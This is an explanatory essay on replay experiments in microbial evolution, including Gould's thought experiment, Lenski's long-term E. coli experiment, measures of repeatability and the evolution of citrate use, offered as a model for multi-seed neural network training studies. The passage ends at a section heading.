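# Replay experiments in microbial evolution as a model for multi-seed studies of neural networks

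## The replay question and the terms needed to test it

A replay experiment tests how far an outcome in evolution depends on accident. Researchers let the same kind of organism evolve several times, from one starting point or from starting points with known differences, and compare the results. Most such experiments use microbes, because they reproduce fast enough for thousands of generations to pass within a few years, and many survive freezing, so a laboratory can keep living samples of its past populations. People who train neural networks face a similar problem. Training involves random choices, so two networks trained on the same data with the same program can come out different. Whether the biologists' methods help with that problem depends on what those methods measure, and the terms for describing this come from a debate about the history of life.

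### Gould's thought experiment

In his book *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life like a tape to some past moment, erasing everything since, and letting it run again. His main case was the Burgess Shale, a deposit of fossils about 500 million years old with a wider range of animal body plans than exists today. Most of those lineages died out. One survivor, *Pikaia*, was the first known member of the chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates. Gould thought that the extinctions might have resembled a lottery among animals that were about equally well adapted. If *Pikaia* had died out too, there might be no vertebrates. He doubted that a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens* again, and he regretted that nobody could check: "The bad news is that we can't possibly perform the experiment."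 Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) quote that remark in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* and disagree with it, because biologists have since performed the experiment many times on a small scale.

Gould's best-known opponent is Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist of the Burgess Shale, who holds that natural selection repeatedly finds the same solutions: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". The disagreement is one of degree. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) observes that contingency no doubt plays some part in evolution, and that the question is how large a part, and at which levels. Blount also reports that Gould first claimed a replay from any past moment would turn out differently, but later required the moment to be distant. On that ground, Gould set aside evidence that lizards on separate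 Caribbean islands had evolved the same set of body types. Laboratory experiments cannot reach back that far, but they can test a smaller claim about closely related populations over years or decades.

The philosopher John Beatty noticed a more basic difficulty: the book describes two different experiments. In one, the tape restarts "from an identical starting point". In the other, somebody makes a small change first: "Alter any early event, ever so slightly", Gould wrote, and evolution takes a radically different course. Blount and colleagues think that Gould's wording on the whole favours the altered restart. Beatty defends the exact one in a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*. He argues that the altered version does not explain where the alteration comes from, and that Gould, in discussing *Pikaia*, starts with all the Burgess animals still alive and asks what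 an independent round of extinction would have done to them. Beatty seems right about the *Pikaia* passage. However, an experimenter need not choose between the two versions, since both are possible in a laboratory and they answer different questions.

### Two senses of contingency

An outcome is contingent if it depends on events that need not have happened. *Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty, 2006) distinguishes two senses of contingency, which match the two restarts. In the unpredictability sense, one starting point can lead to more than one outcome, even in identical surroundings. In the causal-dependence sense, the outcome varies with the starting point, so a lineage's past restricts what it can become. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position does not depend on where it started. Whales do retain a trace of their starting point. Like fish,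 they have no legs, but they still have a rudimentary pelvis inherited from four-legged ancestors. Beatty also combines the two senses, calling a sequence of events contingent when the earlier states were necessary for the outcome but not sufficient.

Eric Desjardins, another philosopher, treats both senses as aspects of path dependence, in which the probability of an outcome depends on the initial conditions, the events along the way, and the order of those events. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, give a numerical example. If a process has an even chance of passing from state A to state B, and an even chance of passing from B to state C, then the probability of reaching C from A is 0.25. If the chance of the first step falls to 0.2, the probability of reaching C falls to 0.1. With the original probabilities, the chance of reaching C doubles from 0.25 at A to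 0.5 at B, and running the process many times from each state would show this difference.

### How identical populations come to differ

Populations that start alike and live in identical flasks can still diverge, because chance enters evolution in at least two ways. Mutation is a change in an organism's DNA, often an error in copying, and nobody can predict which cell will acquire which mutation, or when. Genetic drift is the rise or fall in a genetic variant's frequency through luck in which individuals leave descendants. For example, in the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which Richard Lenski founded in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, a researcher transfers 1 per cent of each population to fresh broth every day. If a new mutant has multiplied to ten cells by then, the chance that at least one of them is transferred is only about one in ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈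 0.096), however useful the mutation may be.

Natural selection is the systematic part of the process, in which variants that survive and reproduce better in a given environment become more common. Blount and colleagues call selection deterministic in this sense, but they warn that the word does not mean inevitable, since a beneficial mutation can disappear by drift while its carriers are still few. A variant's fitness is its reproductive success relative to a reference strain. Experimenters usually measure it by growing the two strains together in one flask and comparing how fast each multiplies. A fitness of 1.1 means that the evolved strain grew 10 per cent faster than the reference.

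Selection might still bring every population to the same outcome. One reason it may not is epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Suppose that an ancestor has fitness 1.00, that either of two mutations alone lowers this to 0.95, and that the two together raise it to 1.10. Each mutation is then harmful unless the other is already present. If one of them persists in a population by luck, that population can benefit from the second. In a population that lacks the first, selection will tend to remove the second whenever it arises. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis.

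Biologists often picture such effects as an adaptive landscape, a metaphor the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each location is a genotype, or complete genetic make-up, and its height represents fitness. Neighbouring genotypes differ by one mutation. Selection tends to move a population uphill. On a smooth landscape with a single peak, populations that start apart will climb towards the same summit given enough time. A rugged landscape has several peaks separated by valleys of lower fitness, and a population can climb a low peak and stay there. In the example with two mutations, the ancestor is on one peak and the double mutant is on a higher one.

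The NK model, which Stuart Kauffman introduced in 1987, makes the link between epistasis and ruggedness exact. It represents a genotype as a string of N sites, each either 0 or 1, and defines fitness as the average contribution of the sites:

F = (1/N) (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

The contribution fᵢ depends on the states of site i and K other sites, and the modeller draws its values at random. When K = 0, the sites act independently and the landscape has one peak. When K = N − 1, a mutation at any site changes every contribution, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitness and the landscape has very many peaks. Parks and colleagues place most real landscapes between these extremes.

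A rugged landscape does not always trap a population. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* that a landscape can have many peaks and still leave the high ones broadly accessible. Blount and colleagues acknowledge that explaining divergent populations by a rugged landscape risks circular reasoning when the main evidence for ruggedness is that the populations diverged.

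### The three designs

A parallel replay experiment starts identical replicates under identical conditions and compares their outcomes. An analytic replay experiment restarts one past run many times from several saved points to see when an outcome became more or less likely. A historical difference experiment lets replicates acquire different histories, then exposes them all to the same condition.

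Parallel replays address contingency as unpredictability, because the replicates start out identical. Historical difference experiments address contingency as causal dependence. If the replicates become alike in the second phase, their earlier histories no longer matter, at least for what the experimenter is measuring. Analytic replays address both senses. Restarts from a single point show how widely outcomes vary, and comparing restarts from different points shows what the intervening history changed. Blount and colleagues consider this design the closest to Gould's own experiment.

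Their review covers 51 laboratory studies on 17 species. Of these, 35 used parallel replays, 5 used analytic replays and 14 used historical differences; the figures add up to more than 51 because some studies combined designs. The reviewers chose the studies for variety and did not do a formal meta-analysis, so the counts are only a rough guide to practice in the field. Parallel replays are the most common partly because almost any replicated evolution experiment is one, whatever question it was meant to answer. Analytic replays were newer in 2018, and they can be very laborious. In *Replaying Evolution* (2017), an article in American Scientist, Blount describes spending most of three years, and testing more than 40 trillion cells, to find out when one LTEE population became likely to evolve growth on citrate.

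All three designs measure repeatability, the degree to which independent replicates reach the same outcome. A claim about repeatability means little unless it is clear whether the outcomes being compared are fitness, traits, genes or individual mutations. Blount and colleagues found that replicates often ended with similar fitness but differed more in the traits and genes behind it. In the twelve LTEE populations, beneficial mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes, but they are rarely the same change in the DNA sequence.

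### Runs, seeds and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the network's error on them (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this step with the next batch, often many thousands of times. A run is one complete training of one network. Runs can differ by chance in their initial weights and the order of their examples, and some methods make further random choices during training. A computer makes these choices with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. Changing the seed changes the choices, and reusing it repeats them.

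A checkpoint is a saved state of the network during training, from which training can resume. An exact continuation requires the weights, the place reached in the data, the state of the random number generator, and any running averages that the training method keeps. A researcher who restores all of these can repeat the rest of the original run, or change the seed at that point to get a new continuation from the same past.

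A run with a fixed seed is therefore deterministic, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. On one philosophical view, such a run would not have a history in the relevant sense. Beatty has written with co-authors that history only really matters in an indeterministic world, and Blount likewise lists a source of indeterminacy among the requirements for contingency. Ereshefsky and Turner object that this view needlessly takes sides in a metaphysical dispute. They note that a fair coin lands heads half the time even if physical causes determine every toss. Their objection fits neural networks well, because nobody can tell from the seed what a run will produce without carrying it out, and the probability of an outcome can mean the share of seeds that lead to it.

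A single training run cannot show what share of seeds lead to an unexpected behaviour. If only one seed in twenty leads to it, a researcher who trains one network still has a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, and cannot tell from that run whether every seed would lead to it. Twelve independent runs that all show the behaviour are far more informative, because they make any share below about 78 per cent implausible (0.78¹² is roughly 0.05). For a quantity such as accuracy, one run gives a value but no indication of how much other runs would vary. Gould faced the same kind of problem with the history of life, which has run only once.

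The parallel suggests that the ancestor in an evolution experiment corresponds to a network's initial state, a frozen sample to a checkpoint, and a replicate population to a training run. If this hypothesis holds, runs from one initial state should agree at some levels and diverge at others. If an outcome depends on an event partway through training, restarts from checkpoints after the event should show that outcome more often than restarts from before it. A new seed usually changes the initial weights as well as the order of the data, so the runs in a typical multi-seed study do not share an ancestor as the twelve LTEE populations do.

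## Replicate populations founded from one ancestor

### Twelve flasks and a freezer

The LTEE is a parallel replay experiment that has run for almost four decades. Lenski began it on 24 February 1988 at the University of California, Irvine, with a clone of *E. coli*, a group of cells that descend from a single cell and are genetically identical apart from new mutations. The strain reproduces only by dividing, so almost all the genetic differences among the twelve populations come from new mutations.

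Each flask holds a simple liquid medium with 25 milligrams of glucose per litre. Every day, the laboratory transfers 1 per cent of each culture to fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before they use up the glucose and stop growing. This takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 doublings, or generations, a day, which adds up to about 500 every 75 days. The laboratory freezes a sample of every population at −80 °C at that interval.

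Lenski built one difference into the populations of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment. Six come from a strain that cannot use the sugar arabinose, and the other six come from a nearly identical strain in which a single mutation restores that ability (*LTEE Updates*, 2025). The mutation does not affect fitness in the glucose medium, but on plates containing arabinose and a dye, the first strain forms red colonies and the second forms white ones.

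In a fitness competition between evolved cells and ancestral cells of the other colour, researchers can count each type before and after a day of growth. Relative fitness is then the ratio of the two growth rates:

w = ln(E₁/E₀) / ln(A₁/A₀)

Here E₀ and E₁ are the numbers of evolved cells at the start and end of the day, and A₀ and A₁ are the numbers of ancestral cells. Suppose a culture starts the day with 50 cells of each type and ends it with 6,000 evolved cells and 4,000 ancestral cells. The evolved cells have multiplied 120-fold and the ancestral cells 80-fold, so w = ln 120 / ln 80 ≈ 1.09.

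The colours also help to detect contamination. Replicates are only informative if they are independent, and a few stray cells moving between flasks could make two populations appear to have evolved the same trait. In 2024 the experiment's laboratory manager, Alexa Morton, plated one of the white populations at 80,500 generations and got red and white colonies in about equal numbers. She first suspected a stray cell. However, each of the twelve populations has a deletion of characteristic length near its genes for using ribose, another sugar, and the red colonies had the length she expected for that population. Sequencing showed that the red cells shared nearly all the mutations of the white cells and had also exactly reversed the original marker mutation, which nobody had seen before in the LTEE. The population has a high mutation rate, and the reversal probably spread because it occurred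 in cells that also carried a beneficial mutation.

Lenski used twelve populations because the machine that shook the flasks had room for twelve. In *The Forever Experiment*, a colleague who joined him at Irvine in 1987 recalls arguing for 30 to 50 populations when Lenski had been using three replicates.

The experiment ran at Michigan State University for about three decades. In 2022, Lenski passed it to Jeffrey Barrick, a former member of his laboratory who was then at the University of Texas at Austin. Barrick has since moved to Michigan State and taken the populations with him. He restarted them there at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, and the laboratory froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. At the usual pace, the populations would reach about 85,000 generations in December 2026 if not interrupted. The pandemic stopped the daily transfers for six months in 2020,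 according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. The researchers then resumed from frozen samples.

### What the twelve populations share

All twelve populations became much fitter, and at first their fitness rose at almost the same rate. Travisano (1993) reports in *Adaptation and Divergence in Experimental Populations of the Bacterium Escherichia coli* that after 2,000 generations mean fitness had risen by roughly 35 per cent, while any two populations differed by only about 3 per cent on average. The gains had also slowed considerably by then, so it seemed possible that all twelve were approaching the same maximum fitness.

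Later measurements are evidence against an upper limit on fitness. Fitness that rises ever more slowly can be described by a hyperbola, w = 1 + at/(t + b), which levels off at 1 + a, or by a power law, w = (1 + bt)ᵃ, which has no upper limit. The power law had fitted the first 50,000 generations better. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) ran more than 1,100 new competitions to compare the curves over 60,000 generations, and the power law again fitted better. They also found small but statistically significant differences in fitness among the populations, some of which reflected differences in mutation rate. Blount and colleagues suggest that the populations are climbing different peaks of the adaptive landscape.

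Several traits changed in the same direction in all twelve populations. The cells became larger, and their DNA coiled differently. The ancestor needed about an hour to start growing after a transfer, whereas the evolved bacteria start almost at once, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). All twelve populations also lost the ability to grow on ribose, which the flasks do not contain.

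The replicate populations also often acquired mutations in the same genes. Barrick, Yu and colleagues, in *Genome evolution and adaptation in a long-term experiment with Escherichia coli* (2009), sequenced the genomes of cells from one population at six points up to generation 40,000. They then checked 14 of the genes or gene regions that had mutated in this population for mutations in the other eleven populations after 20,000 generations. All eleven had mutations in *pykF*, which encodes an enzyme for breaking down sugar; *nadR*, which regulates other genes; and the group of genes for using ribose. Seven had mutations in *spoT*, a gene involved in the response to starvation, and three had mutations in *topA*, which affects DNA coiling. Only two of the 14 regions had no mutations in any other population.

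Barrick and colleagues concluded that nearly all of the mutations in this population were beneficial, even though they built up at a nearly constant rate for 20,000 generations while the fitness gains slowed. Biologists usually associate that pattern with neutral mutations, which spread by chance without helping the cells. Part of the evidence was the absence of synonymous mutations, which alter a gene's DNA without altering the protein it encodes. All 26 of the single-letter changes found within genes altered the protein, and random changes would have produced that result only 0.07 per cent of the time. Barrick and colleagues also had data on nine mutations, each from a strain that differed from the ancestor only in that mutation, and eight of the nine raised fitness significantly.

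### Where the populations differ

Populations often had mutations in the same genes, but almost all of the mutated versions that Barrick and colleagues compared differed between populations. For example, every population lost the function of its ribose genes, but the deletions had different lengths. Mutations at many positions can disable a gene or adjust what it does, and one such mutation is enough.

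The populations also came to mutate at different rates. In six of the twelve, a defect in DNA copying or repair greatly raised the mutation rate. In the population that Barrick and colleagues sequenced, which was one of the six, the genome had 45 mutations at generation 20,000. A lineage with a defect in the gene *mutT* was present by generation 26,500 and soon took over, and by generation 40,000 the genome had 653 mutations. Most of the later mutations were probably neutral. From the number of synonymous changes, they estimated that the mutation rate had risen at least about 70-fold.

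In some LTEE populations, two or more types have lived side by side for tens of thousands of generations. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026) reports such lasting coexistence in 75 per cent of the populations. Lenski and his colleagues had expected each strongly beneficial mutation to drive its competitors extinct, because all the cells in a flask depend on one sugar. Only one of the twelve populations has become Cit+, after about 31,000 generations.

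### Differences that appear on other sugars

At 2,000 generations, the populations had closely similar fitness when grown on glucose. Travisano suspected that they had become better at using glucose by different means. If so, the differences might show on another sugar. He therefore ran the same kind of competition against the ancestor with maltose or lactose instead of glucose.

Improvement on glucose carried over very unevenly to maltose, even though maltose consists of two joined glucose units. Some populations did much better on maltose than others, and the differences on lactose were also large. According to a post on the website of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, the variation on maltose was at least ten times that on glucose. If this compares standard deviations, the variance was at least a hundred times greater.

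This is probably because glucose and maltose enter the cell by partly different routes. The LTEE flasks contain no maltose, so selection favours any mutation that improves growth on glucose, whatever its effect on growth on maltose. Two mutations can therefore improve growth on glucose equally but have very different effects on growth on other nutrients. Travisano extended the tests to twelve nutrients, chosen partly by how they enter the cell, and concluded that the populations fell into at least six groups with different adaptations for taking up glucose.

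Some new environments do not reveal such differences. Travisano also evolved twelve populations from the same ancestor on maltose for 1,000 generations. They improved on maltose much as the first twelve had improved on glucose, but they were still alike when he tested them on glucose. Someone who had tested only these populations on glucose might have concluded that replicate populations adapt through the same underlying changes. In a two-phase experiment, Travisano also moved descendants of the glucose populations to maltose to test whether their differences would last.

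Similar variation appears in antibiotic susceptibility, a trait that matters to medicine. In a study listed by the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, a population's history and random differences among clones both significantly influenced how susceptible the bacteria were to antibiotics they had not been exposed to. A statement about repeatability should therefore name the environment as well as the level of measurement. After 2,000 generations, the populations had nearly the same fitness on glucose but quite different fitness on maltose.

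### Measuring overlap between two lines

A list of genes that mutated in many populations shows where evolution repeated itself, but it does not give an overall degree of repeatability. One simple measure compares two populations at a time. If A is the set of mutated genes in one and B the set in the other, their overlap is:

S = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The vertical bars stand for the number of genes in a set, and A ∩ B is the set of genes mutated in both lines. S is 0 when the lines share no mutated genes and 1 when their sets are identical. Ecologists use the same quantity, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, to compare the species at two sites. If one line has 10 mutated genes, another has 8, and they share 4, then S = (2 × 4) / (10 + 8) ≈ 0.44. If the two lines never have the same change at the same position in those four genes, S for exact mutations is 0. With more than two lines, S can be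 averaged over all pairs.

Heat adaptation provides a much larger test of how overlap depends on level. In *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (2012), Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues evolved 115 populations of *E. coli* for 2,000 generations at 42.2 °C, the highest temperature at which the bacteria could persist in that medium. The common ancestor came from an LTEE population that had already spent 2,000 generations in the same medium at 37 °C, so most of the new adaptation was likely to be to heat. The team then sequenced the genome of one clone from each population. They excluded one line, which had developed a high mutation rate and had 73 mutations. The other 114 lines had 1,258 mutations in total, about 11 each.

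Fitness rose markedly in every line, to an average of 1.42 relative to the ancestor. Below the level of fitness, the average overlap between two lines depended heavily on what counted as a match:

| Level | Two lines match if they have | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | The same change in the DNA | 2.6% |
| Gene | Any mutation in the same gene | 20.2% |
| Operon | A mutation in the same group of genes that the cell reads as one unit | 24.5% |
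| Functional unit | Mutations in genes whose products work together | 31.5% |

The figure for exact mutations excludes synonymous mutations. Tenaillon and colleagues defined the functional units themselves by grouping the genes with more than five mutations into ten units. One unit covers RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and proteins that work with it.

The gene *ybaL* shows why overlap is so much greater for genes than for mutations. It mutated in 65 lines, through 38 changes to single amino acids, 23 small insertions or deletions, three large deletions and one insertion of mobile DNA. Losing the gene's function seems to help in this environment, and many different mutations can break a gene. Tenaillon and colleagues were more surprised to find a similar variety in RNA polymerase, which the cell needs to survive.

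An average over pairs of lines can hide distinct groups. Each of the 114 lines had a mutation in the RNA polymerase genes *rpoB* and *rpoC*, or in *rho*, whose protein stops the copying of DNA into RNA, but lines with a polymerase mutation rarely had a *rho* mutation. Each of these two kinds of mutation was associated with its own set of further mutations. Tenaillon and colleagues inferred at least two routes of adaptation, and lines that took different routes did not differ in average fitness (P = 0.96). Suppose half the lines take each route, with an overlap of 0.4 within a route and 0 between routes. The average over all pairs is then about 0.2, the same as if every pair overlapped by 0.2. A matrix of all the pairwise values would distinguish the two cases.

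These patterns suggest epistasis. Seven of the genes or functional groups, *ybaL* among them, never had more than one mutation in the same line. If the first mutation disables a gene, a second would add little. But a group of six genes that keep the cell rod-shaped had 54 mutations, never two in the same line, even though none of these genes had lost its function. Tenaillon and colleagues propose that one beneficial mutation can make tens or hundreds of others useless or harmful and make a different set beneficial.

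### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two lines would sometimes share a mutated gene even if mutations fell at random. *E. coli* has slightly more than 4,000 genes. If mutations were equally likely to hit any of 4,000 genes, each of the 8 genes mutated in the second line of the example would have a 10/4,000 chance of being among the 10 mutated in the first. The expected number of shared genes would be 8 × 10/4,000 = 0.02, far below the 4 in the example.

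Broader categories increase the overlap expected by chance, so a null model, which predicts the results in the absence of the effect under study, must use the same categories as the data. Suppose the 4,000 genes form 100 equal groups, and 10 random mutations occur in one line and 8 in the other. The lines would then share 0.74 groups on average, and the expected S would be about 0.09, compared with about 0.002 for genes. Random data would therefore show some increase in overlap from mutations to genes to functional units, so each figure should be compared with the expectation for its own level. At the gene level, the result of the 115-line study far exceeds chance, with a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁰ that random placement would produce the observed concentration of mutations in *ybaL*.

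Some genes are more likely to mutate than others, because longer genes have more sites where a mutation can land and mutation rates vary along the genome. If pᵢ is the probability that a random mutation lands in gene i, then two lines with m and n mutations are expected to share approximately mn(p₁² + p₂² + …) mutated genes, provided that the probabilities are small. When all 4,000 genes are equally likely to mutate, the sum of squares is 1/4,000, and lines with 10 and 8 mutations are expected to share 0.02 genes, as before. If half of all mutations instead land in just 40 of the genes, the expected number rises to about 0.5, some 25 times higher, even without selection.

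Large deletions in the heat-adapted lines show that this is a practical concern. Of the 119 deletions longer than 30 letters, 82 (69 per cent) were identical in two or more lines, compared with 157 of the 634 mutations (25 per cent) that changed a single amino acid. Many of the deletions began or ended at insertion sequences, short stretches of mobile DNA that occur in several copies. The cell's machinery can join two copies and cut out the DNA between them, so the same deletion can arise repeatedly. Lines may share such a deletion because it is useful, because it happens often, or both.

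The synonymous mutations in the same genomes are a useful comparison because selection mostly doesn't affect them. The 114 lines had 36 of them, and no two lines shared one. This suggests that hotspots for single-letter changes were not a major cause of repetition, though 36 mutations are too few to exclude every hotspot.

A better null model also matters more when a gene has mutated in a few populations than when it has mutated in all of them. In the population that Barrick and colleagues studied, only about 1 per cent of genes had mutated by generation 20,000. If each of the other eleven populations had a 1 per cent chance of a mutation in a given gene, the probability that all eleven would have one is 10⁻²². Even if the gene were ten times as likely to mutate, the probability would be only 10⁻¹¹, so selection is the only reasonable explanation for *pykF* and *nadR*. For a gene that mutated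 in three of the eleven, the probability of three or more populations having a mutation is about 1 in 6,500 at a rate of 1 per cent, but about 1 in 11 at 10 per cent, which is unremarkable. Populations with a high mutation rate can easily reach rates like that, which is a good reason to analyse them separately.

One practical method is to keep the number of mutations in each line fixed and place them at random thousands of times, with probabilities that reflect gene length and the rates of different kinds of mutation. The observed overlap can then be compared with the simulated values. *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment with phage* (Regoes, 2026) reports a more complete version, in which computer simulations reproduced the whole experiment without selection. The experiment followed four populations of a small bacteria-infecting virus for 412 generations.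 Among more than 80,000 viral genomes, there were several cases of the same full-length genome evolving independently, more than the simulations could explain. Because of these parallels, a standard method for inferring migration between populations, which assumes neutral evolution, detected significant migration between lines that had never been in contact.

### Starved bacteria and other organisms

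Repeatability can be much higher than in the heat experiment. In July 2015 a group at the Technion in Israel put *E. coli* into five flasks of rich medium and never fed them again. Most cells soon died, and the survivors have lived on the remains of the dead ever since. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (Zion, Katz and Hershberg, 2024) covers 637 sequenced clones from the first six years. In clones with a normal mutation rate, about 88.5 per cent of mutations fell in 265 regions that had mutated in at least two populations. Those regions make up only 5.7 per cent of the genome.

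Even exact mutations often recurred in this experiment. More than 90 per cent of the clones had a mutation in *rpoB* or *rpoC*. Lineages with one particular change in *rpoC* appeared early in all five populations and were undetectable in all five by day 127, so the order of events was also partly repeatable. Zion and colleagues attribute the high repeatability to strong competition for scarce food, combined with there being few ways to begin adapting.

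The 88.5 per cent figure is not comparable with the 20.2 per cent overlap between genes in the heat experiment. The first counts a mutation if any of the other four populations has one in the same region, whereas the second is an average over pairs. Zion and colleagues also pooled many clones from each population over six years, which made matches more likely. A proper comparison would require the same statistic for both experiments, calculated from similar numbers of clones and mutations.

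Although evolution was highly repeatable, some mutations may still have depended on others, a form of contingency. Zion and colleagues looked for pairs of regions that mutated together in the same lineages more often than expected. In total, 351 pairs met the criteria of three measures of association, and about a third of the repeatedly mutated regions belonged to at least one such pair. In 294 of the pairs, the mutations in one region always came first. For example, mutations in *crp*, which regulates many other genes, preceded mutations in 51 other regions. Such associations can arise indirectly, through a third mutation, so most of the pairs are only candidates for dependence until someone tests them. An earlier experiment had supported one case, in which mutations in two parts of the system that controls fatty acid use together let the bacteria grow on a compound that their ancestor could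 not consume.

The result also depends on the set-up. Other laboratories that starved *E. coli* for long periods did not see the mutations in RNA polymerase, and the Technion group found that using a smaller volume of medium was enough to slow adaptation and make it less repeatable. The RNA polymerase mutations in the heat experiment had not appeared in more than 20,000 generations of the LTEE population that supplied its ancestor, and Tenaillon and colleagues concluded that they were specific to high temperature.

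*Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, which covers 10,000 generations of evolution, reviews earlier experiments in which biologists evolved many budding yeast populations. Here too, the same genes and pathways changed repeatedly, even when the populations came from very different strains, but the exact mutations and their order were usually unpredictable. Fitness followed a regular course, with gains that shrank over time. The genes involved differ substantially from those in the LTEE, as expected, since the two organisms have different genes and adapted to different media.

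### What more replicates add

More replicates make rare outcomes easier to detect. If an outcome occurs in one line out of 20, the probability of seeing it at least once in n lines is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46 per cent with 12 lines and 99.7 per cent with 115. More lines also give better estimates of common outcomes. When the true share is one half, the standard error of the observed share is about 14 percentage points with 12 lines and 5 points with 114. The number of pairs of lines rises from 66 to 6,441, but the pairs are not independent, because each line belongs to many of them. An average overlap between pairs is therefore less certain than the number of pairs would suggest.

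Having many replicate lines matters most for detecting which mutations tend to occur together or apart. In the heat experiment, 17 of the 114 lines had a mutation at one position in *rho*, 18 had a mutation at one position in *rpoB*, and none had both. If the two mutations occurred independently, 2.7 lines would be expected to have both, and there would be about a 4 per cent chance that none did. With 12 lines, the expected number would be 0.3, so finding none would not be evidence of a pattern. When Tenaillon and colleagues compared the whole of *rho* with *rpoB* and *rpoC* together, mutations in the two groups clearly tended not to occur in the same line (P < 0.000003).

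The number of replicates needed depends on whether a study looks at mutations, genes or functional units. Tenaillon and colleagues counted the different mutations, genes and functional units in random subsets of their lines. As they added lines, the number of different genes and functional units levelled off, which suggests that fewer lines would have been enough to find the main targets. The number of different mutations was still rising steeply at 114 lines.

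The difference follows from the coupon collector's problem, in which each packet contains one coupon chosen at random from a set. With L equally likely coupons, n draws yield on average L[1 − (1 − 1/L)ⁿ] different ones. A hundred draws from 20 coupons will almost certainly include nearly all of them, but a hundred draws from 850 will include about 94 different ones. Tenaillon and colleagues fitted such a model to the genes that had mutated more than three times and estimated that at least 850 positions could produce a beneficial mutation. The estimate would be higher, possibly several thousand, if positions differ in mutation rate or benefit.

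Extra lines cannot make up for a short experiment, however. Only one of the 115 heat-adapted lines developed a high mutation rate within 2,000 generations, whereas half of the LTEE populations did so over a much longer period. The LTEE's twelve populations have also gone through about a million generations combined, compared with 230,000 for the 115 lines. An outcome that needs several successive mutations may not appear in any line if every line is stopped early, and a hundred more lines of the same length would probably not reveal it either.

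## Replaying the evolution of citrate use in E. coli

All twelve LTEE populations had citrate in their flasks from the first day, but only one evolved the ability to grow on it, after about 31,000 generations. With only one success in twelve, researchers could not tell whether that population was lucky or had already become different from the others. Using frozen samples, they could restart the population from many points in its past and see when the new ability became likely.

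### An unused food supply

The medium contains 139 micromoles of glucose per litre and 1,700 of citrate. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate holds about twelve times as much carbon. The citrate is largely left over from earlier work. According to Blount, the microbiologist Bernard Davis added it to an early version of the medium around 1949 because it helped penicillin kill growing bacteria, which was useful for isolating certain mutants. Citrate also keeps iron dissolved so the bacteria can absorb it, but this takes far less citrate than the recipe provides. Later laboratories kept the recipe unchanged.

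*E. coli* has the enzymes to break citrate down, but when oxygen is present it can't bring citrate into the cell as food. Without oxygen, it can use a transport protein called CitT, which brings in one citrate molecule while sending out a smaller molecule, usually succinate. Microbiologists have long treated the inability to grow on citrate in air as a defining trait of the species. Before the LTEE, the only published report of a spontaneous Cit+ mutant was Barry Hall's in 1982.

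Billions of mutations occurred in each LTEE population during its first 30,000 generations, and the genome has only about 4.6 million base pairs. Every possible single-base change had therefore probably occurred many times in each population. If one such change were enough to allow citrate use, the trait should have appeared early and repeatedly.

### The discarded culture

On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper noticed during the daily transfers that one population, Ara−3, was much cloudier than the rest. A cloudier flask contains more cells, and in the past the cause had always been contamination by a foreign microbe that could eat citrate. Cooper spread a sample on plates, and the colonies looked and smelled like *E. coli*, but the laboratory followed its usual rule and discarded the culture. On 21 March it restarted Ara−3 from the sample frozen at generation 33,000.

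On 10 April the laboratory's manager, Neerja Hajela, reported that the restarted culture was cloudy too. Within days it was about ten times as cloudy as the other populations. This time the researchers tested whether the cells could grow on citrate, and they could. The cells also carried the mutations in *pykF* and *nadR* that distinguish Ara−3 from the other eleven populations, so they were not contaminants.

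This unplanned restart repeated the expansion of the citrate users but not their origin, because the frozen sample already contained some. Blount and his colleagues later tested 1,280 clones from seven samples. They found no Cit+ cells at generations 30,000, 30,500 or 31,000. The share was about 0.5 per cent at 31,500, then 15 and 19 per cent in the next two samples, and only 1.1 per cent at 33,000, just before the expansion. If they divided the clones evenly, they tested about 180 per sample and would miss a type that made up 1.6 per cent of the population about one time in twenty. The trait may therefore have arisen somewhat before generation 31,500.

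The fall to 1.1 per cent suggests that the first Cit+ cells were poor at using citrate and were nearly outcompeted by cells that had become better at growing on glucose. Weak Cit+ cells might therefore have gone unnoticed in other flasks too. The researchers searched for them in the other eleven populations, using 220 cultures without glucose and more than 3,500 clones, and found none.

### Two hypotheses

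Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in a 2008 paper, which is also the second chapter of Blount's thesis. The first was that the trait needs a single extremely rare mutation, such as the reversal of a particular stretch of the chromosome. That mutation could occur in any population at any time, and Ara−3 got it by chance. The second was that the trait depends on one or more earlier mutations that Ara−3 had acquired, which made the last step possible or effective.

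Both explanations fit a single late success, but they predict different results when the population is restarted. If the mutation is just rare, restarts from the ancestor should produce Cit+ cells as often as restarts from generation 32,000. If the trait depends on earlier mutations, restarts from after those mutations should produce Cit+ cells more often than restarts from before them. The share of restarts from a given point that produce Cit+ cells measures potentiation, and the replays test whether this share rose during the population's history.

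### Three replay experiments

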